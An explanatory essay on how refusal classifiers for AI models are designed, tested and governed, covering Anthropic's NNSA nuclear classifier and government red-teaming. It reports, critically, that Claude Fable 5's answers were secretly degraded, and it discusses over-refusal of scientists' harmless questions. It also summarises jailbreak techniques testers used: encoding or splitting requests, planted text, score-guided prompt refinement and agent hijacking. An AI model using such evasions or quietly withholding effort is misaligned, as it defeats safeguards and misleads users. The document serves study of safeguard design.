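# Who should write the policy behind AI safeguards that governments and AI companies build together

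## What is a refusal classifier, and what does writing its policy involve?

A nuclear engineering student and a person who wants to build a bomb can ask an AI model similar questions, because reactors and weapons rest on the same physics. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that AI companies often cannot tell from a chat which of the two is asking. Blocking too many questions would deny the student help with ordinary coursework, but blocking too few could help the bomb builder, so someone has to write a policy on which questions to block. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Department of Energy, wrote part of this policy for Anthropic's Claude models. It drew up a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into an automated filter.

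A refusal classifier is an automated filter that runs beside a model, labels requests or answers, and can block, reroute or flag them. Its developers train it to apply a classifier policy, a set of written rules with categories, boundaries, examples and exceptions. A safeguard is co-developed when a company builds the system and a state body supplies categories, test cases, attacks or approval. Who should write the policy for a co-developed safeguard depends on what the policy must contain, which is much more than a list of forbidden topics.

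### Classifiers and trained refusals

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without using a classifier. That behavior is then part of the same network that does the model's other work, so changing it means retraining the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller system with a single job, so a company can retrain it, tighten it or switch it off for one customer without changing the main model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such an exemption for some users with a business need. Staff vet these users by hand, and the real-time classifiers then do not restrict the model's output for them.

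Refusal training can even make it harder for a model to apply a precise policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared several starting points for building a classifier and got the best results from a model with no refusal training. They think this is probably because a model already trained to be harmless has its own notion of harm. It may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, although their written rules covered only chemical weapons.

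### From written policy to working filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the standard public account of how rules become a filter. It describes a policy, called a constitution, that is written in ordinary language and has one half for harmful content and one for harmless content. In the published example, the harmful half covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on them. A list that governments agreed on by treaty therefore sets part of the boundary. The harmless half is longer and permits explanations of school chemistry, medicines, cleaning products and cooking. Anthropic's short illustration is a policy that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

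The harmless half also includes counterfeiting money and running phishing scams. Anthropic does not consider these harmless, but they fall outside the subject of the chemical weapons classifier, so the classifier is trained to ignore them. Including the harmless half improved robustness to attack by over 40%. A classifier that cannot recognise innocent chemistry has to run at a looser setting to keep wrong refusals down, which lets more attacks through. The permissions in a policy therefore help the classifier block attacks, and they also keep it to its original purpose.

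The next step is to turn the rules into examples. A language model without safety training writes many requests across the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Each example is labeled harmful or harmless according to the part of the constitution it illustrates, so a vague phrase in the rules can produce many doubtful training examples. To limit wrong refusals, the team added innocent requests from contractors.

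Training on these labels produced two classifiers in the 2025 design, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. As the answer appears, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passes a threshold at any point, the system stops the answer. The system cannot take back text already on the user's screen. In a check on 10,000 answers to attack prompts, about 1.2% had revealed harmful material before the system stopped them.

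Sharma and colleagues chose their threshold by searching for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrong refusals under fixed limits. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and a rate of 5% for single questions. Those figures are a judgement about how much inconvenience to innocent users is acceptable, and they do not follow from the chemistry.

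An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product, though it resisted attack well. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it (attack it with permission in order to find its weaknesses), and about 183 took an active part. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a domain. The improved version blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-made jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with only its trained refusals. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a public trial in February 2025, Anthropic found that four participants got through all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

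A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that examines the answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to split or disguise harmful material so that each looked innocent alone. The new system works in two stages. First, a probe screens every exchange, which needs little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing, but the user doesn't notice it. In some 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%.

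The refusal rate on live traffic fell to 0.05%, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The new architecture probably accounts for only a small part of that drop, and most of it seems to come from retraining and from where the team set the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older two-classifier design with its threshold set for 0.1% refusals on WildChat, it refused 0.073% of live traffic.

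### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless request the classifier blocks or flags. A missed case, or false negative, is a harmful request it lets through. The scores below are invented, for a classifier that blocks every request that scores above its threshold.

| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework on half-lives | harmless | 0.05 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
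| Question about a news story on a nuclear test | harmless | 0.35 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Disguised request for weapons help | harmful | 0.45 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Graduate question on reactor fuel | harmless | 0.55 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Open request for weapons help | harmful | 0.90 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| **Errors** | | | 1 missed | 1 false positive | 2 false positives |

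No threshold gets all five requests right, because the graduate's question scores higher than the disguised request. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 catches the disguised request but also blocks the graduate's question. Lowering it to 0.3 blocks the news reader as well, without catching any more harmful requests in this table. A cautious company might still choose 0.3, since the next disguise could bring a harmful request's score down to 0.38. The extra blocked requests form a safety margin. They are probably harmless, but the company blocks them on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin this way and says that the company made it much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

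Small percentages also mislead when harmful requests are rare. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages and so sends 500 of them a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750 a day, yet a test with equal numbers of good and bad messages would barely show the difference. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that 100 of a million requests to a chatbot are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. Anyone who gives flagged conversations to an investigator should know that ratio.

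Average error rates also don't show which users bear the errors. The improved 2025 classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's classifiers likewise affected working scientists much more than most users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions dropped from 93% to 56% with the classifiers running. In the first week, even the question "What is protein?" set off the biology filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

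Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, developers have to change the scores, which usually means revising the policy text. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, made new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then triggered the switch about 85% less often in the company's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked as dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

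The same post counts some blocked requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, uses the term for requests the classifier "is not intended to block", which can exclude requests blocked deliberately. Under that definition, a company could report fewer false positives just by declaring a wider margin, without helping any user. Here, a false positive is any harmless request that the classifier blocks or flags, whether deliberately or by mistake.

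### The six decisions inside a policy

"Writing the policy" bundles together six decisions, and different people can hold each of them.

1. Which subjects the classifier covers. Chemical weapons are an easy choice. But Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against requests aimed at building frontier language models, a subject in which Anthropic has competitors.

2. Where the boundary runs within a subject. Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, and may not do so in compiled programs, where the Anthropic system card judges the technique more common among attackers. Innocent people do the second kind of work as well.

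3. How cautious the threshold is. Two companies could adopt the same constitution word for word and, with different limits on wrong refusals, run very different filters.

4. What happens on a hit. The system can stop the answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or leave the user alone and flag the conversation for later review. For requests about building language models, Anthropic at first chose to make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company abandoned the secrecy after researchers accused it of sabotage. Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed this and said he would rather have seen the category dropped altogether. It stayed, which shows how separate this decision is from the first.

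5. Who sees the flagged data. Users of Fable 5 must accept that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days, as the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out. Anthropic has also promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. Neither commitment follows from any definition of a dangerous request.

6. Who may change the rules. Anthropic published its cybersecurity categories, in four tiers, with a warning that the classifiers might change in response to feedback or experience. Its 2025 safeguards report says it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days. Whoever holds this power can undo the other five decisions, so a carefully negotiated list of categories is worth little if one party can rewrite it next week.

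### Four roles for the state

A state can take part as author, tester, approver or customer, and each role gives it a hold on different decisions.

An author supplies the substance of the rules, as the NNSA did with its nuclear warning signs. This role most directly affects the policy's subjects and boundaries, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check when the expertise behind the rules is classified.

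Testers attack the system once it has been built. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) red-teamed prototypes of the first Constitutional Classifiers, and both it and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, attacked versions of the 2026 system. Testers don't need a say over the policy's text to do this, but their findings can still push it toward refusing more. A team hunting for jailbreaks reports harmful requests that the classifier missed, and has no particular reason to look for harmless ones that it refused, such as a chemistry student's question.

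An approver can influence all six decisions without drafting any of the policy, because it can withhold permission, which gives the company a strong reason to offer whatever change will get its product back on sale. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended both models. Working with officials, the company trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

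As a customer, the state wants the model to work. The government of Alberta, for example, uses Claude to find and fix security flaws in its own systems, which is close to what cybersecurity classifiers restrict. Such a customer has reason to want a narrower safety margin, or at least an exemption for itself.

One government can hold several of these roles at once. By the summer of 2026, the US government had written nuclear indicators for Anthropic through the NNSA, tested the company's safeguards through CAISI, and decided when its newest models could return to the market. A company in that position may find it hard to treat the government's suggestions as optional.

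## How did Anthropic and the US nuclear agency build a classifier together?

The NNSA maintains the American stockpile of nuclear weapons, and much of what its staff know about designing them is secret. Anthropic could train a classifier, but it could not judge alone which nuclear questions are dangerous. The two organisations took about sixteen months to go from first tests to a working classifier. For most of that time, NNSA staff were attacking Claude to see what information they could get out of it, and nobody was writing rules.

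### Red-teaming in a top secret environment

Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released two years later. The red-teaming began in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November. NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. It did not disclose the testers' findings.

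No public order required this work. The White House memorandum that called on the Energy Department to test AI models in classified settings came in October 2024, six months after the red-teaming began. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) then presented the department and the NNSA as leaders of the government's work on such risks.

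US law treats nuclear weapons information differently from most other information, which helps explain the secrecy. Most information becomes classified only if the government owns or controls it and an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons from the moment the data exist until the government releases them. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule can apply to people who have never seen a government document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

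It is uncertain how far the courts would support the rule. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

An AI company still has good reason to be careful. On a literal reading of the Act, a model might produce restricted data by piecing together weapons data from public physics papers, and employees might do so by writing a detailed exam to test the model. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. The Opus 4.6 system card explains that the NNSA runs them and gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", which Anthropic does not publish. The agency therefore knows more than the developer about how much nuclear help Claude can give.

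### From a list of indicators to a filter

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. Anthropic describes the list as a way to distinguish conversations that may concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote it at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the list is controlled but not classified. Anthropic's engineers can therefore work with it, but the public cannot read it.

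Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. The company published an example of its chemical weapons constitution, but the nuclear rules are not public, and it has not disclosed the threshold.

The two sides then had to check the classifier, but the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So they used synthetic prompts, which are artificial requests written for testing. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate many more, both concerning and harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

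Anthropic's account implies roughly this division of the six decisions that make up a policy:

| Decision | Who took it | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Both, by agreement | Nuclear weapons development |
| Boundary | NNSA, through its list | A one-sentence description |
| Threshold | Anthropic, with NNSA comments on test scores | Test results, but no threshold |
| Action on a hit | Anthropic | Flagging, then a second review |
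| Access to flagged conversations | Anthropic | The NNSA worked with synthetic prompts during development |
| Later changes | Unclear: the NNSA wrote the list and Anthropic runs the software | Nothing |

Because of this division, neither side can check all of the other's work. If one indicator flagged large numbers of medical physicists, Anthropic could see this in its traffic, but it might not know why the NNSA included the indicator or how dangerous it would be to drop it. The NNSA would know why it included the indicator, but it would learn about the physicists only if Anthropic described the problem.

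Public accounts differ on whether the safeguard covers radiological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that it would also withhold information useful for a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NNSA's red-teaming did cover radiological risks, but Anthropic's description of the list mentions only nuclear weapons. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers questions about hospital radiation sources.

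### Does the classifier block anything?

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, when it was already running on some of Claude's traffic. The company described it as an experimental addition to its safeguards, used for monitoring as part of a wider system for identifying misuse.

Some press reports described a stronger tool. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier could block "concerning" conversations. It gave building nuclear reactors as an example, although Anthropic considers nuclear energy a harmless subject. Salem likewise wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block risky conversations.

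Anthropic's own account does not support either report's description of what the company deployed. Every concrete case in it concerns a conversation that the classifier flagged, and none involves a blocked answer. This suggests that the classifier detected possible misuse without interrupting the user's conversation. Anthropic does say that the classifier works in real time, so the company could probably use it to block answers. Anthropic also warns that an overcautious system might refuse nuclear engineering coursework, which may have encouraged the misreading.

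### What 300 prompts can show

On the synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios first reported the 5.2% of concerning requests that the classifier missed as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later corrected the story.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the number can be estimated from the percentages. The classifier made no false positives, so the 3.8% of prompts it mislabeled must be the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning ones it missed. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that means about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 81 harmless ones.

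Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to establish that false positives are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts, there would still be about a 5% chance that it flagged none of the 81. The result of no errors is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%. The estimate of missed cases rests on more prompts but is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%.

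Almost no nuclear conversations are dangerous, which makes a false-positive rate of 3.6% harder to tolerate than if half of them were. If 100 conversations in a million were concerning, the invented proportion from the earlier chatbot example, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false-positive rates. The last column shows how many harmless test prompts the classifier would have to handle without a single error for a test to support each rate at 95% confidence.

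| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 95 | 0.3% | 81 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% | about 30,000 |

The real false-positive rate may be nearer the bottom of the table than the top, but Anthropic's test is too small to show this. A classifier with a rate of 1% would have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81 harmless prompts, and one with a rate of 0.1% or 0.01% would very probably flag none. At the rate in the bottom row, about half the flagged conversations a reviewer opens would be concerning, compared with about one in 380 at the rate in the top row.

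The headline accuracy of 96% is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the invented traffic above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

All of these calculations assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, and there are two reasons to doubt the test apart from its size. First, Anthropic may have tuned the classifier on the same prompts it later used to score it. Axios reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic describes repeated rounds of revision but does not say whether the final figures come from prompts it had set aside. If they don't, the classifier would probably do worse on new prompts.

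The other reason is that the labels depended on the NNSA, whose examples shaped the prompts and whose staff checked the results. The test therefore measured how well the classifier agreed with the NNSA, not whether the NNSA had drawn the boundary in the right place. If the list wrongly treats some ordinary physics question as a warning sign, flagging that question would count as a success.

### False flags on news from the Middle East

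Anthropic suggested that the test results meant the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In real traffic, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons back into the news. Anthropic does not name the events, though the timing fits the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

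Anthropic caught these mistakes in a second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the system correctly classified the exchanges as discussions of current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts don't cover, and that several safety tools work better together than one does alone.

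The second step could help because the classifier had only flagged conversations, not blocked them, so users still got answers and there was time to look at the context. If the same classifier had refused requests on its own, people asking about the news would have been denied answers before any review began. If Anthropic ever turned the nuclear monitor into a filter that blocks, its record as a monitor would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on users. Review still has a downside for users, because Anthropic's systems examined these conversations more closely only because people had asked about a war.

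Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude in routine tests by members of its own red team, who did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts, since the testers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But that also means they were not trying to evade it, and Anthropic has not published a detection rate for people who know about the classifier and disguise their questions, as a competent weapons programme presumably would.

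### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The institute summarises her view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

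Khlaaf made a related point about the red-teaming to *Wired*. If the NNSA questioned a model that had not been trained on sensitive nuclear data and got nothing dangerous out of it, the result would not show whether the model's defences were good or it simply had nothing sensitive to reveal. She considers a result like that, together with common nuclear knowledge, a weak basis for a list of risk indicators.

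Her criticism of the tests is hard to answer while the results stay secret. It is weaker as a criticism of the list, because the NNSA's experts already know about weapons and could write useful warning signs even if they had learned nothing from Claude. Anthropic does say, however, that the red-teaming informed the list.

The claim that the classifier is moot also depends on the assumption that a model needs secrets to be dangerous. The Phillips case suggests otherwise. A student got as far as a paper design using public sources, and a model might help someone find and combine such sources faster. Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, raised this possibility with *Wired*, though he was not very worried about current models in most cases. The Phillips case can also support Khlaaf's scepticism. If an undergraduate could manage a paper design in 1976, a lack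 of design knowledge may not be what stops most would-be bomb builders, who also need weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by *Wired* replied that much of the company's safety work, including the classifier, prepares for future risks. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the classifier is useless today, because models improve quickly and a filter is easier to refine before it is urgently needed. It does not answer Khlaaf's point about the tests, because a precaution against future models also needs evidence that it would work on them.

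Stephenson worried mainly about secrecy. He welcomed cooperation between AI companies and the government, but pointed out that when information is classified, everyone else has to trust the people who decide what goes into such a classifier. He also wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind. The reply about future risks addresses neither point.

For nuclear weapons, the trust he describes may be worth giving, because the boundary has a physical basis and an attacker might use a full public list to learn which questions to disguise. But secrecy removes the easiest check on scope creep, the use of a tool beyond the purpose that justified it. Anthropic says the list does not cover discussion of nuclear policy. If a later version added, say, questions about accidents at weapons laboratories, outsiders would have no earlier text to compare it with. An independent reviewer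 with permission to see the list could compare versions without publishing them, but Anthropic's account does not mention one.

### What happened to the classifier afterwards

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy the arrangement. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool, but Anthropic itself referred more narrowly to similar safeguards that developers could build "in partnership with NNSA". The list belongs to a government agency, so a company that wanted to use it would presumably need that agency's cooperation. No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the list or the classifier.

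The partnership ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to nuclear safeguards. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

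An order of this kind would not by itself have removed the classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already had the list of indicators. But it could have ended the NNSA's testing of new models and its advice on revising the indicators, neither of which Anthropic can replace. The classifier would then have kept applying the old indicators, and Anthropic could not have asked the agency whether they still fit.

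Anthropic's 2026 system cards show only part of what followed. The Opus 4.6 card, from just before the order, still describes the partnership as active and as informing "targeted safety measures". At that point, Anthropic's danger thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding thresholds in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, cover only chemical and biological weapons. Its contents list has a chapter of tests for those two kinds and none for nuclear weapons.

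The June card also lists the subjects of the classifiers that block or reroute requests: chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, frontier AI development, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Nuclear weapons are not on the list, which fits the evidence that Anthropic used the nuclear classifier only for monitoring. The omission does not show that the company switched the classifier off. Neither card makes clear whether it still runs, or on how much of Claude's traffic.

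## What do government testers decide, and how much of it is public?

The NNSA decided what the nuclear classifier should flag, and Anthropic built the software. On other subjects, AI companies have written the rules themselves and invited governments to attack the resulting safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI run these attacks under voluntary agreements, which give them no formal say over what a model may answer. They still have some influence on the rules because they choose which attacks to try and which answers to report as failures.

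### What the testers could see, and what they found

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the tests as covering biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". OpenAI gave the testers its internal guidance on those policies, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switch off some defences to examine the others separately. OpenAI suspended its account bans for them, so they could continue after attempts that might have got an ordinary user banned.

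The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in detail. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policy, or training its classifiers further. Some weaknesses had little to do with the classifiers' judgement. Certain product settings let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

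By the end of the tests, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. But bans were turned off during the tests, so the tests could not show how quickly OpenAI would ban an attacker, or whether the attacker could simply open new accounts.

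CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, was closer to ordinary security testing. CAISI found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. When it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

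Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similarly deep access. Both government teams attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release. They had access to unprotected models, details of the safeguards' design, records of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. With the scores, a tester can change a prompt a little at a time and keep each change that makes the classifier less likely to flag it, which an ordinary user cannot do.

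The testers found that they could mislead early classifiers with planted text and hide harmful requests by encoding them or splitting them into harmless-looking parts. They also built software that refined a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguard architecture because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

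Nearly everything the public knows about these tests comes from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's aims of informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems, then refers readers to the two companies' posts. Neither post includes the testers' reports or the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refused before and after the changes.

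### When testing becomes writing

Whether a tester also helps to write the policy depends on what the company changes in response. The cases below are hypothetical.

| What the tester reports | What the company might do | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A disguise that gets forbidden material past the classifier | Train the classifier on similar disguises | The text stays the same, but the classifier may start refusing harmless requests that look alike |
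| A dangerous answer that the policy permits | Widen the forbidden category | The tester has moved the boundary |
| An answer in a grey area, which the tester grades as harmful | Label similar answers as harmful in training | The tester has settled what a vague phrase means |
| Too little evidence that the safeguard is strong enough | Lower the threshold or delay the launch | The tester has made the filter more cautious |

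OpenAI's published examples all concern ways around rules it had already written. OpenAI mentions corrections to how it enforced its policy on biological misuse, but no changes to the policy itself. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent required even less judgement about policy, because taking over a user's session would be a failure under almost any rules.

The testers may have had more influence on Anthropic's rules. The company gave them its specific prohibited requests and its criteria for grading answers, so they started from its definitions. But Anthropic also credits them with advice on "evidence requirements" and with finding places where its threat models (its assumptions about who might cause harm and how) needed more support. Policy writers use threat models to decide which requests are dangerous, so advice on a threat model can change which requests are prohibited even if nobody proposes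 a new rule. Anthropic gives no example of this happening.

Under UK AISI's guidance, the developer defines what counts as a safeguard failure. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, and in the first the developer states the requirements its safeguards must meet. It can derive them from its own usage policy. For example, a ban on malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI also recommends that the developer state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.

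In the remaining steps, the developer describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence. It also sees value in giving the final justification to outside reviewers and possibly publishing it with the sensitive parts removed.

Writing the requirements first makes it harder for a tester to raise the standard halfway through, or for a company to lower it after a bad result. But someone still has to decide what "malicious" means and choose the requests that the testers will try. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI wrote with outside researchers, experts in threat modelling design a set of requests to represent the main paths to harm. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer uses the effort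 this takes to estimate how much the safeguards would deter real misuse.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer could set thresholds for such measurements and use them to decide whether to release a model. The experts who choose the test requests would then strongly influence that decision. If they work for the government and include many borderline questions about virology, the company will need a stricter virology filter to pass, regardless of its written policy.

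AISI's guidance also has a gap on wrong refusals. Its example of a requirement concerns only misuse, and its summary of the five steps does not mention them. A filter that refused every question about biology would satisfy a requirement to prevent biological misuse. A developer could close the gap by adding a limit on wrong refusals to its requirements, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they chose the threshold for their 2025 classifier.

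### The June 2026 executive order

The American public never had a full view of its government's tests. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had agreements for access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every leading developer. CAISI published reports on some AI systems but stopped in 2026, around the time the White House gave security agencies the leading role in testing.

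President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military and intelligence networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This cut-off, which the order calls a threshold, determines which models the framework applies to. It is unrelated to the score at which a classifier acts.

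Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The order does not let these agencies write a classifier's policy, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. But reviewing a model before launch could give officials some of the informal influence over safeguards that they would have if their approval were required. Ten days after the order, the government imposed its restrictions on Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider measures like these alongside the order, including how they affect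 whether companies comply. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product for weeks may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

### A finished framework that the government won't publish

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that officials would not disclose its contents. The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, says these included Meta, Nvidia and the three that had seen the draft. Officials told the companies that the public would not get to read the framework.

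Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed at these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them later. Various officials share the review, no single office is in charge, and companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. The framework also limits access by employees, which Nolan takes to mean the company's own staff.

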